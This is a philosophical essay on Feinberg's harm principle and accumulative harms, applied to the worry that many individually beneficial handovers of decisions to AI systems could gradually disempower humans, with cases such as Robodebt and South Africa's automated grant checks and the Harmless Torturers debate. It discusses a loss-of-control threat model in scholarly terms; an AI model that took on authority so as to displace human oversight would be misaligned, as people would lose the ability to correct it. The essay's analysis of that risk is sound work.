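# Accumulative harms and individually harmless contributions to human disempowerment by AI

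## The harm principle and the handing of decisions to AI

An accumulative harm is one that many people's acts produce together, when no single act is enough to cause it. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1926–2004) used the term in a four-volume work on what a state may make criminal, where he asked how the law may treat people whose own share in such a harm does no noticeable damage. Some AI researchers have since described a possible harm that seems to be of this kind, though Feinberg never considered it. People and institutions would hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, each for good reasons, and humans together would lose the ability to steer and correct their economy, culture and government.

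Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system settle its claims, and the system does the job well. Payments arrive sooner, and every claimant gets what the law allows. Nobody loses anything, and if the system later goes wrong, people outside the office can put it right. A claimant can appeal to a judge, a minister can order an inquiry, and the office in the next town still employs caseworkers who can assess a claim by hand. Then the court hands its appeals to an AI system, the ministry hands over its inquiries, and the banks and the other offices hand over their own decisions, each with good results. After that, there may be nobody left who can tell that a result is wrong, or who has the practice to correct it.

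Australia's Robodebt scheme gives some idea of how much outside correction matters. From 2015 the government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded repayment wherever the average suggested they had been overpaid benefits. The scheme was "not technically an AI system", as a lawyer remarks in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, but it settled by calculation what officials used to check. Tribunals rejected the averaging in numerous cases and the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Human checks failed for years, but a court eventually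 forced the scheme to end, and it could do so because its judges did not depend on the scheme's calculations.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. It argues that institutions that rely on many different people are less likely to fail all at once, and that several parties can lose control at the same time without anyone else gaining it. Institutions may also lose the staff who have experience doing the work. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association, a trade union, warned in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that the benefits ministry no longer had the staff to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The union also predicted more mistakes, though this forecast should be discounted somewhat because the union has jobs to defend.

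### Mill's principle and Feinberg's two refinements

A state that wanted to limit such handovers would need to justify overriding the people who make them. The best-known test is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill stated in *On Liberty* (1859). Society may compel an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill applied the principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties, and he required that the conduct be likely to harm someone else.

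Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, treats the harm principle as one of several "liberty-limiting principles". Under each principle, a certain kind of consideration is always a relevant reason for a criminal law, even if other reasons outweigh it in a particular case. Under the harm principle, there is a good reason for a criminal law if it would effectively prevent or reduce harm to people other than the person it restrains, and no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values.

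The first refinement is that preventing harm is always a good reason for coercion but not always a decisive one. Mill had already granted something like it. He observed that whoever wins a post by competitive examination profits from the disappointment of the losers, and that society rightly leaves the winner alone. Similarly, a ban on AI decisions at the benefits office could have a good reason behind it, because it would prevent some wrongful refusals. It could still be a bad law if the delays hurt more claimants than the refusals did, or if a right of appeal to a human official would work equally well.

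Feinberg also dropped the word "only" from Mill's principle, so his version of the harm principle leaves open whether there are other good reasons for criminal laws. He used "liberalism" for the further claim that the only good reasons are preventing harm to others and preventing serious offence to them. This claim excludes paternalism (restricting people for their own good) and legal moralism (forbidding conduct because it is immoral in itself).

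His second refinement concerns the word "harm". Feinberg explains in *Harm and Self-Interest* that a person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, meaning that she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in health and a sufficient income, since people need them for whatever else they want. In the harm principle, a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also violates that person's rights. Both conditions are necessary. The losing candidate in the examination suffers a setback, but no one has violated the candidate's rights. A stranger who crosses a field without permission and tramples nothing violates the owner's right without setting back any of the owner's interests. An official who refuses a grant to a woman legally entitled to it harms her, because the refusal both sets back her interests and violates her rights.

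Consent therefore matters a great deal. Feinberg adopts the old legal maxim that people are not wronged by what they consent to, and Mill likewise exempts conduct that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". If an investor who understands the risks lets an AI system manage her savings and it loses them, she is poorer, but nobody has harmed her in Feinberg's sense. The benefits office is different because its manager cannot consent on behalf of the claimants.

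Feinberg, who did not have machines in mind, also says that bad luck or an earthquake can defeat an interest, but only human beings, singly or in groups and organisations, can "invade" one. Harm in the usual legal sense requires an invasion. If that is right, a mistake by an AI system counts as a harm only through the people who built the system, chose it or relied on it. The law therefore has to find somebody's act, but in the benefits case and its many copies, many people's acts contribute and each looks innocent.

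### What delegation to AI is

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person would otherwise make. Computer scientists often define the word by the work handed over. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for example, defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. But who decides matters more for the question of control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people judge separately how much work an AI should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should stay. A clerk who has software type up her ruling has delegated labour, but if she signs whatever ruling the software writes, she has delegated the decision.

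Some arrangements fall in between. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects benefit claims for review, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The department says that staff will make all decisions. That may be true of every payment, but choosing whom to investigate is also a decision, which an official would otherwise have to make. To the extent that staff follow the model's selection, they have delegated that decision.

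The stakes of handing a decision to AI vary enormously. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists features of a task that bear on the stakes, including its criticality (how bad a failure would be), its reversibility and its verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). Three examples show how these features change together.

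- **An employee's email.** She lets an assistant decide which messages deserve an answer and draft the replies. A poor draft costs her a minute, and she can see that it is poor.

- **A national grant.** South Africa set up a monthly payment of 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) for people with no income, and from 2022 its regulations in many cases treated the verdict of an automated check of bank accounts and government databases as final. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the results in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money held for a relative, and applicants could appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the stricter digital process, though the totals do not reveal how many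 of those who dropped out were entitled to the money. The High Court struck down the regulations in January 2025, and the government appealed.

- **A country's laws.** Legislators ask an AI system which bills to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. They still vote. A mistake here can touch everyone and take years to surface, and whoever tries to check the advice may need another AI system to make sense of it.

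The grant system is also an easy case for the harm principle. A refusal set back an applicant's interest in having enough to live on, and if she had a legal right to the money, it violated that right too. Condemning a delegation that wrongs people directly requires no theory of accumulation, but the principle is harder to apply when a delegation goes well.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is humans' loss of their collective ability to steer and correct their economy, culture and government. It happens through many small steps, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems now serve human wants tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for example, cannot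 neglect them altogether. The paper argues that as AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken and trouble in one system spreads to the others. For disempowerment to count as permanent, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people also lose, for good, every realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence on AI or a period of delegation is not enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

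Kulveit and his co-authors argue that humans can drift into disempowerment even if every AI system follows its instructions. For example, a bank's system cuts bad loans, a ministry's system drafts regulations faster than the ministry's lawyers could, and a newspaper's system finds the stories that keep readers on the page. None of these organisations has asked for a society in which enough people still understand lending, law and the news to notice when something is wrong. They also have little reason to ask, since a firm that keeps humans in charge of every decision bears the whole cost of doing so, may lose business to a rival that does not, and gets only a small part of the benefit.

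Faithfulness can even be part of the problem. Human officials and soldiers sometimes resist orders, and rulers have had to take that into account. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to appeal to governments partly because a system under firm control does not challenge its principal out of personal conviction. Tomašev and colleagues describe something similar on a small scale. Employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that they carry out without thinking them over. For current AI systems, the zone includes nearly every instruction that does not trigger a safety rule, such as a request to process the next thousand claims.

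Mill worried about a human version of this problem. He imagined a country in which the railways, banks, universities and charities had all become branches of the government, and the ablest people worked for it. The public outside would then be "ill-qualified, for want of practical experience, to criticise or check" the bureaucracy, and a more skilfully built administrative machine would make the evil worse. Yet he put the case at the end of his essay, among questions that he said "do not turn upon the principle of liberty". He could treat it separately from that principle because his remedy was for the state to take on fewer functions, which coerces nobody. But private banks and households decide for themselves whether to delegate to AI, and a government that wants to make them hold back has to restrict their liberty.

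### The puzzle

Some delegations wrong someone directly, as the South African regulations did. A great many others work as intended, and these may be enough by themselves to bring about gradual disempowerment. The following argument concerns only this second group.

1. Each of these delegations, taken by itself, harms nobody. It sets back no one's interests, or violates no one's rights in doing so.
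2. The harm principle supports restricting an act only if that act harms other people.
3. Therefore the harm principle supports restricting none of these delegations.
4. Together, however, the delegations may cost humans their collective control, which would be a disaster for nearly everyone.
5. Therefore a society that restricts liberty only to prevent harm may have no ground for restricting any of the acts that together produce the disaster.

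The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise. Premise 1 fails if a contribution too small for anyone to notice can still be a small harm, or a wrongful share in a large one. Premise 2 fits Mill's wording, which concerns the conduct of the person restrained. It fits Feinberg's less well, since he asks whether a law would prevent harm, and a law might do that by limiting acts that are individually harmless. One could also keep both premises and drop the "only" in step 5, by accepting a reason for coercion other than harm. That would allow the restriction but abandon the liberalism that Feinberg set out to defend.

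## What an accumulative harm is

The harm principle is easy to apply when one person breaks another's arm. *Harm to Others* (Feinberg 1984) also analyses harms that are harder to attribute to anyone, including public, aggregative, imitative and accumulative harms. Feinberg thought the principle alone gave legislatures too little guidance in such complicated cases, so he developed "mediating maxims", supplementary rules for applying it.

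Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, reports that under Feinberg's definition, an accumulative harm must harm some person and have many contributors, none of whose actions is enough to cause it alone. Kernohan's example is car exhaust. No single car emits enough to do any harm, but the exhaust of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level.

The people who contribute to an accumulative harm need not cooperate, know of one another or even do the same thing. Cars, boilers and a copper refinery can together spoil a city's air. Each contribution may do some harm, as long as none is enough to cause the harm in question by itself. In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, Spiekermann (2014) discusses examples such as plastic bags, driving and eating bluefin tuna, and calls the single act "almost or perhaps entirely" harmless, which allows for both possibilities. Whether such an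 act does a tiny harm or none is a separate dispute.

An accumulative harm need not be public either. Kernohan observes that pollution is often both public and accumulative, but a harm can be one without the other. A single factory that poisons a whole town's air does a public harm that is not accumulative. If ten thousand people each telephone the same small shop once, they can ruin its trade for the week, which is an accumulative harm that falls on one shopkeeper.

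### A lake with a hundred households

Suppose 100 households live around a lake and drink from it. Each discharges 1 kg of waste into the lake a week, and the current carries the waste away before the next week begins. The water is safe up to a weekly total of 60 kg. Above that, people fall ill.

When all 100 households discharge, the total is 40 kg above the safe limit. Each household contributes only a sixtieth of what the lake can safely take, so no household's discharge is enough to make the water unsafe by itself, and the illness fits the definition. If one household stopped, the total would fall only to 99 kg, and even if 39 stopped, the remaining 61 kg would still make the water unsafe.

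If forty stop, the other sixty can go on discharging without making anyone ill. Allowing every discharge makes the village ill. Banning them all prevents the illness, but it also forbids sixty discharges that would have hurt nobody. Feinberg's remedy is a middle course that caps the total and licenses shares of it.

Whether a household's kilo makes the water unsafe depends on how many other households discharge. If exactly sixty others do, the kilo is a pivotal act, meaning the single contribution that carries the total past the threshold. With any other number, it makes no difference to whether the water is safe. If the households empty their tanks one after another, the sixty-first spoils the water, but only because of its place in the queue, since its kilo is the same as everyone else's.

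The contributors to an accumulative harm must be different people. If one household carried 61 kg down to the lake in sixty-one trips, no single trip would be enough to spoil the water, but its trips together would be, so the household would have done an ordinary harm slowly.

### Smooth damage, sudden damage and an unknown threshold

Suppose first that the damage rises smoothly. Each kilo above 60 adds 50 hours of illness, spread evenly over the 100 households. At 100 kg the village suffers 2,000 hours of illness a week, or 20 hours per household. If one household stops, it prevents 50 hours of illness, or half an hour per household, which probably nobody would notice. Still, each household that stops does some good until the total falls to 60 kg. If twenty stop, they halve the illness.

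Some pollutants may do damage from the first kilo. The 60 kg figure would then mark only how much illness the village had decided to tolerate. The definition is also harder to apply to such pollutants, because a single kilo is enough to cause half an hour of illness in each household, but not nearly enough to cause all the illness they suffer.

Now suppose that the damage happens all at once. The lake stays clear up to 60 kg of waste. At 61 kg, algae take over and cause the full 2,000 hours of illness, and further waste makes things no worse. If twenty households stop discharging, they achieve nothing, because 80 kg is as bad as 100. But when exactly 61 households are discharging, any one of them can spare the village all 2,000 hours by stopping. A household that stops therefore prevents either all of the illness or none of it, and it can't tell which unless it knows how many others are discharging.

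The village may not know where the jump comes. Suppose that, on its best information, the highest safe total is equally likely to be any whole number of kilos from 41 to 80. A limit of 60 kg then carries a 19 in 40 chance of disaster, because the lake fails if its true safe total is anything from 41 to 59. To reduce the chance to one in ten, the village must set the limit at 45 kg. If the true figure is 60, the village then gives up 15 kg of harmless discharge every week and never finds out. It could raise the limit a little at a time and watch the water, but that is sensible only if the lake would recover from a mistake.

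*Regulating a Thousand Cuts* (2025), a book on the law of cumulative environmental problems, calls for rules that specify a threshold, meaning a condition from which any further change would be unacceptable. A legal threshold may therefore reflect a judgement about what people will tolerate, even where there is no natural point at which the harm suddenly increases. The book also calls for rules that allow these thresholds to be revised without "shifting baselines" that mask the harm. If inspectors compare a lake's water only with the previous year's, a 2 per cent annual decline never looks alarming, but after thirty years the water quality has fallen by about 45 per cent.

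### Overdetermination

A harm is overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough alone. For example, two enemies each put a fatal dose of poison in the same man's tea, so he would have died even if one of them had held back. One household's restraint would not have made the lake safe at 100 kg either, but that harm is not overdetermined in this sense, because one kilo alone would have left the water safe.

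| Case | Was this act enough alone? | Would stopping this act alone have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoner with a fatal dose | Yes | Yes |
| Two poisoners, each with a fatal dose | Yes | No |
| The lake when 61 households discharge | No | Yes |
| The lake when 100 households discharge | No | No |

Both lake cases are accumulative, because the definition depends only on whether one person's act is enough to cause the harm alone. People who say that their contribution "makes no difference" are usually thinking of the other question, whose answer changes with the number of contributors.

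The philosophers Derek Parfit and Neil Feit have tried to deal with overdetermined harms by looking at groups of acts. On their approach, a group of acts harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of those acts occurred. In the tea case, that group is both doses. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* rejects this approach on the ground that such groups make nobody worse off in the cases that prompted it, and keeps the requirement that harming makes a difference for the worse.

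The lake example raises another difficulty for the test because it has no single smallest group. With a sudden jump at 100 kg, any forty discharges form a smallest group, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose forty households from a hundred. If the test were amended to count every such group, every household would belong to a group that does harm. But each would belong only because of how many others discharged, which is hardly a reason to single it out.

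### Drinking, imitation and competition

Aggregative harm comes from an activity that is usually harmless but sometimes harmful, such as drinking. Suppose that 1,000 people go out drinking, and five of them drive home and each hit and injure someone. Each injury is caused by one driver acting alone, and the other 995 drinkers contribute nothing to it. In the lake example, by contrast, all 100 households put something in the water.

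A legislature can often target the harmful instances of an activity like drinking, for example by forbidding drunk driving but not drinking itself, but it cannot pick out the harmful kilos in the lake. Feinberg nevertheless groups aggregative and accumulative harms when he summarises his maxims, and for both he wants rules that avoid blanket permission and blanket prohibition. This makes sense, because a total ban on either kind of activity would stop much harmless conduct. The wrongful refusals in South Africa's automated grant system are more like drunk driving than like the lake, since each refusal was enough on its own to harm a particular person.

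An imitative harm depends on someone else deciding to copy. Von Hirsch (2014) reports in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory* that Feinberg discussed fictional violence that might eventually lead others to real violence. Feinberg thought the law might prohibit such depictions if their authors intended the harm or contributed to it recklessly or negligently. Von Hirsch objects that this considers only the author's state of mind, and that Feinberg had no further theory of when one person must answer for what another chooses to do.

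An imitative harm can result from a single contribution, since one film might be enough to inspire one killing. But someone must choose to imitate the film, whereas waste builds up in a lake even if the households ignore one another. Imitation and accumulation can also occur together. If a family starts discharging waste because it has seen its neighbours do so, imitation has added a contributor to the accumulation that makes the water unsafe. A firm that hands decisions to AI because its rivals have done so may likewise be adding to an accumulative harm through imitation.

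Feinberg also lists "structured competitive harms", which differ from the harm to the lake. In Mill's example of an examination, a candidate can lose the post because of a single better paper, so nothing has accumulated. A fair defeat is also not a harm in Feinberg's strict sense.

### Whether the contributors do wrong

Harm in Feinberg's strict sense requires a violation of rights. The villagers' illness plainly set back their interests, but if no law forbade the discharges into the lake and all the households acted alike, it is hard to say whose act violated anyone's right.

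Feinberg, quoted in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law* (Lin 2006), finds "nothing inherently wrongful or right-violating" in driving a car, generating electricity or refining copper. In his view, there is no prior standard of wrongfulness for industrial pollution, so "wrongful" has to mean unlawful under the rules by which an agency allocates permits. Those rules must be fair and efficient.

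This looks circular. The harm principle supports a rule only if the rule would prevent harm, harm requires a wrong, and here nothing is wrong until the rule exists. One way out is to say that the villagers may have a right to safe water that the hundred discharges together violate, even though no household wrongs anybody by discharging its own kilo until someone has set the shares. The permit rules would then turn a right against everybody into a definite duty for each household. This seems compatible with Feinberg, who denies only that the activities are inherently wrongful, not that people have a right against being poisoned.

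Kernohan argues that rights, as H. L. A. Hart, David Lyons and Joseph Raz understand them, cannot justify the protection people need from pollution that is both public and accumulative, though he accepts that they are adequate for dealing with a single source of pollution. If he is right, anyone who wants to keep Feinberg's definition of harm needs either a different theory of rights or an explanation of how a group can violate a right when none of its members does.

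Lin avoids the problem by leaving wrongfulness out of his definition of harm. For environmental law, he defines harm as a setback to human interests that a community's norms treat as significant. He gives the example of a brickyard that predates the houses around it and complies with every regulation. He argues that nobody could call its operation wrongful, even though its noise and dust surely harm the neighbours. He suggests that Feinberg needed wrongfulness because he was writing about criminal law, which punishes people.

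Lin's definition suits the lake well, because limiting the waste matters more to the village than assigning blame. But since the definition doesn't require a wrong, a candidate who loses a fair examination may also count as harmed, provided that the community takes careers seriously. Lin can reply that harm only gives the state the authority to consider regulation, and that whether it should regulate depends on other considerations. That reply is reasonable, but Lin must then use those considerations to settle much of what Feinberg settled by appealing to rights.

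### The garrison threshold

People can do damage together by adding something harmful, as the households do to the lake, or by taking away something useful. Feinberg considers a case of the second kind in *Harm to Self*, where he defends Mill's line between conduct that mainly concerns oneself and conduct that concerns others. Nearly every self-inflicted injury costs the public something, which can make the line look doubtful. If fifty thousand people a year kill themselves, by choice or through recklessness, the treasury loses their taxes and pays for death benefits, ambulances and the workers who clean the roads. Feinberg admits this, but he thinks that in modern Western societies one person's self-harm often costs others too little to justify burdensome restrictions.

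Feinberg then imagines a place where this is not true, a fort where settlers are under attack. The men are shooting, the women are loading muskets, and the children are putting out fires started by burning arrows. At the height of the fighting, one defender, whom Feinberg casts as John Wayne, becomes bored and depressed and leaves his post to kill himself, saying that his life is his own business. Feinberg replies that it is everybody's business, because the fight is so close that one withdrawal could decide the outcome. He says there is no distinction in the fort between not helping and positively harming.

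This claim needs support because the defender attacks nobody. Feinberg offers some in the first volume, where he argues that omissions can sometimes cause harm and that the harm principle can therefore justify a law requiring easy rescues.

The fort example works like the lake example in reverse. If 100 people defend a wall that needs 60, 40 can leave safely, but the fort falls if one more leaves. John Wayne's case is unusual because the garrison has no one to spare, so his departure alone endangers the others. Most people who withdraw from a common task are more like the first 40 to leave.

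A society can reach the same point slowly, as more and more people withdraw from it and each withdrawal seems to concern only the person who makes it. Feinberg gives the example of people who spend all their waking hours in an opium or heroin dream. If one person lives like this, or even ten thousand, and they support themselves, it may be no one else's business. When ten per cent of the population does so, he says, they become parasitical and the society approaches the threshold of serious public harm. At fifty per cent, the rest may be unable to maintain a community at all.

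Feinberg uses the term "garrison threshold" for the point at which one more withdrawal endangers everyone else. As a society approaches this threshold, the harm principle applies more strongly, until it supports a ban on any further withdrawals. The state can then forbid them to protect other people and needs no paternalistic reason.

The two percentages can only be illustrations, since he gives no calculation for either. Headcounts are also a poor guide, because community life goes on in most rich countries even though roughly half the population, counting children and pensioners, has no paid job. It is also puzzling that self-supporting people should become parasites merely because there are more of them. Presumably the difference is that too few people are left for common tasks such as defence and nursing. That depends on who withdraws and what they used to do, since a fort, for example,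 can spare most of its musicians but very few of its gunners.

If a benefits office no longer employs anyone who can assess a claim by hand, it has withdrawn in something like this sense, even if it serves its own claimants well.

### Whether the state could conscript people into useful lives

If the opium smoker harms others by contributing nothing, it seems that a monk does too, and so does a surgeon who retires at 45 to paint. A state could use the garrison argument to make all of them work. Such a policy would be supported by what Feinberg calls the benefit-to-others principle, under which it is always a relevant reason for a prohibition that it is necessary to produce some benefit for people other than the person it restrains. Feinberg's liberalism excludes this principle. The objection is that the garrison threshold brings it back by describing a missing benefit as a harm.

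Feinberg's defenders can reply that the argument applies only near the threshold. In ordinary times the surgeon's patients can go to another surgeon, and her retirement means a longer wait at most. Near the threshold, withdrawing deprives other people of safety they have now and cannot replace. Even there, a state short of surgeons has no case for a criminal law if higher pay or more training places would work as well at no greater cost. The compulsion would also be limited to the common task, so the settlers' need for John Wayne on the wall that afternoon would give them no claim on how he spends the rest of his life.

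This is a good answer for ordinary times. It does allow the state to compel people to serve in an emergency, but many liberals already accept that in wartime conscription. The greater difficulty is knowing when a society is near the threshold. Everyone in the fort can see the attackers, but a large society is more like the village that does not know how much waste its lake can take. A government that wants obedience therefore has a motive to announce that the danger is close. Feinberg's account could help such a government justify compulsion, because he holds that the harm principle already has some force as the threshold approaches, before the next withdrawal would be disastrous.

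Feinberg would allow the state to prohibit further withdrawals, which also raises a question of fairness. Taken literally, his rule lets people who took up opium early carry on, while a latecomer who wants the same life must go to work. The sixty-first household at the lake could likewise complain of unfairness. A nearby threshold is a reason to limit the total, but it does not determine who should have to hold back.

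## Whether an act that makes no difference can do harm

The puzzle about AI starts from the premise that a delegation that works well harms nobody by itself. Philosophers have argued about premises of this form for decades, mostly using cases unrelated to AI. Some think that if enough acts of one kind do great harm, at least some of those acts must individually make things worse, so no such premise can be true of every act in the series.

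The best-known case is Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers. In the version that the philosopher Julia Nefsky gives in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a machine sends an electric current through a victim, and a dial with a thousand settings controls its strength. A thousand people each turn the dial up by one notch. The notches are so small that the victim never feels any difference between one setting and the next, yet by the last setting he is in excruciating pain. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much if she had left the dial alone.

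### Parfit's two answers

Parfit's more direct answer is that a harm can be real even if its victim cannot perceive it. Spiekermann notes that Parfit's original story had a thousand victims. If each torturer raises the current by one notch for all of them, and one notch does a thousandth of the harm of the full current, each torturer does as much harm as if she had tortured one person by herself.

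Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can increase without anyone feeling it, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He leaves room for other kinds of imperceptible harm. Feinberg's definition also allows for them, because it measures harm by people's interests rather than their feelings. A clerk who takes a cent from a pension every week sets back the pensioner's interest in her income even if she never notices. But this does not explain how an act could do harm if it leaves everyone's interests unaffected.

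Parfit's other answer is to look at what a group of people do together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. As with the two poisoners, neither makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit infers that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. By this reasoning, each torturer acts wrongly without harming anyone, so Parfit can keep the premise that each contribution is harmless.

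### The chance of being pivotal

When people say that their acts make no difference, Kagan replies that the acts might. He imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and each order makes 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. On average, then, each purchase causes one chicken's worth of suffering, just as it would if the butcher replaced chickens one at a time. The average is the same with bigger crates, because a purchase is less likely to trigger an order but each order adds proportionally more chickens.

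The general formula is:

expected harm of one act = chance that the act is pivotal × size of the harm

Suppose that 10,000 people each act once, and that the acts do no harm until their number reaches an unknown threshold, which triggers 50,000 units of harm. The threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 10,000 acts, so each act has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the harm, and its expected harm is 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 units. If each person gains 3 units by acting, each act has an expected net harm of 2 units, although it is 99.99 per cent likely to do no harm.

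As at the lake, the final total matters, not a person's place in the queue. Kagan points out that if 67 people buy chickens, even the fiftieth customer makes no difference, because the other 66 purchases would still have led the butcher to order a second crate. In the example with 10,000 acts, if everyone else acts, one more act makes a difference only if the threshold is exactly 10,000. The chance of that is also 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is still 5 units.

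### When the expected harm disappears

The figure of 5 units depends on people's ignorance. Suppose they learn that the threshold lies at the 6,000th act and that the other 9,999 people will certainly act. One more act then has no chance of being pivotal, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts this. He says that if he knew for certain that 66 other people would buy chickens that day, his own purchase would add no suffering, and a moral theory concerned only with results could not condemn the purchase unless it encouraged others to buy.

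The expected harm of one more act can be close to zero even when it is uncertain how many others will act. Suppose the threshold lies at the 6,000th act and each of the other 9,999 people independently has a 90 per cent chance of acting. About 9,000 of them will act, give or take a few dozen. One more act is pivotal only if exactly 5,999 others act, which has a chance far below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If each of the others instead has a 60 per cent chance of acting, the chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 120, and the expected harm of one more act is about 400 units.

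Dividing the harm equally among the contributors would hide this, and Parfit gives another reason not to do it. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, four rescuers are enough to save them, and four people are already willing to go. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people by herself. If five rescuers divide the credit for a hundred lives, each gets twenty, which suggests that she should join them. But the four would have saved the miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die and no one extra is saved.

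Slack in a system can also make the expected harm much smaller. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Mark Budolfson has argued that details such as buffers in a supply chain may give people reason to think they are far from any threshold. For example, a shop might throw away about 200 unsold chickens a week and change its order only if sales move by more than 200 from their usual level. If sales rarely vary by more than 50, one fewer customer will almost always lead the shop to throw away one more chicken, not to order fewer.

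Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends the expected-harm approach, replies in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) that if some steps from a harmless total to a harmful one are less likely than average to make a difference, others must be more likely. That is true of the whole series of possible totals, but people act only at the total they reach. If the shop's sales never approach the point at which it changes its order, none of its customers is at a step that is more likely to make a difference. The average is a sensible estimate only for someone who has no idea where in the series she is.

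Budolfson also has an argument, quoted in Vance's *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, about harms that build up over time. If one person's emissions carried the climate past a tipping point, someone else's would have done so almost immediately anyway. How much this matters depends on the harm. Suppose people perform 10,000 polluting acts a year, and passing the tipping point causes 50,000 units of damage a year until some fixed date. One act brings the start of the damage forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes, and the damage in that time is again 5 units. But if the harm is a single loss, such as the extinction of a species, suffering it 53 minutes sooner is hardly worse.

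Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, applies expected harm to a lifetime of emissions. He estimates that global emissions during his lifetime will cause 540 million deaths over a thousand years. A person in a high-emitting country contributes about one two-billionth of the total, so the expected harm of her emissions includes about a quarter of a death. Cullity compares her emissions to dumping toxic waste near a town, which can be reckless even if the waste never reaches the water supply. But his calculation depends on the assumption that her emissions are as likely as anyone else's to trigger a harmful process, and he thinks an argument based on what emitters do together is stronger.

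### Whether some act must make the difference

In the Harmless Torturers, no notch seems to have any chance of being pivotal. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. Suppose someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At setting 0 he answers no. If each setting feels no different from the one before, he must answer no every time. But at setting 1,000 he is in agony and answers yes, so at least one notch must change how he feels.

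Kagan thinks the change may be slight. The victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might notice no difference when he compares settings 66 and 67, but still find that 66 feels the same as no current and 67 does not.

In a 2011 reply that Vance quotes, Nefsky rejected the appeal to a chance of making a difference. She argued that in some cases the boundary between one morally relevant outcome and the next is vague, so one more act can never make the difference between them, just as plucking a single hair never makes a man bald. *What Is the Point of Helping?* also rejects the appeal as untenable.

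Spiekermann defends the possibility of such cases. Someone may be unable to tell one patch of colour from the next all the way along a row, and yet easily tell the first from the last. "Feels the same as" might therefore hold between all the neighbouring settings on the dial without holding between the two ends. Spiekermann also shows that the following four claims can't all be true:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on that act's own consequences.
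- An act is wrong only if it can be expected to cause harm that someone experiences.
- In some cases many acts together cause such harm, though no single one changes what anyone experiences.
- Every contribution in such a case is wrong.

Parfit gives up the first claim when he appeals to groups, and the second when he appeals to imperceptible harms. Kagan denies the third. Spiekermann would weaken the first, because he thinks an act can be wrong if it could cause harm together with other acts that people might perform.

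Chappell sides with Kagan, arguing in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that the troublesome cases are always misdescribed, because either many acts each make a very small difference or a few acts trigger large ones. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) he adds that the vagueness is often only in the words. It may be unclear when a fish population stops having a "healthy ability" to recover, but the number of fish is precise. A referee objected that there is no definite point at which overfishing stops a population from recovering, because luck plays a part. Chappell replies that even if the point depends on luck and nobody can know it, one more fish can still make the difference.

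Chappell rejects an argument from emergence for the same reason. Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compare climate harm to the sliminess of oil, which no single molecule of oil has. Chappell replies that adding one molecule to a large collection can still change what the collection does. For instance, the crystal structure of ice requires at least 275 water molecules, so the 275th can make the difference. If the harm is a matter of chance, each addition can slightly raise its probability.

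Chappell seems right about physical events. Someone dies or survives, and a fish stock recovers or collapses, even if it is hard to say in advance how many acts would change the outcome. Nefsky's objection is more persuasive for pain, where the harm is an experience and people may not be able to place its boundaries exactly. But even if every harm has a threshold, an act's expected harm may still be zero, because the total number of acts may be nowhere near that threshold.

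### Participation and fairness

If some acts make no difference, people may have other reasons to avoid them. Nefsky tests several proposed reasons on Drops of Water, another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand men lie in the desert, suffering from thirst. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, which is too little to change how he feels, but most of the pints together would relieve his thirst.

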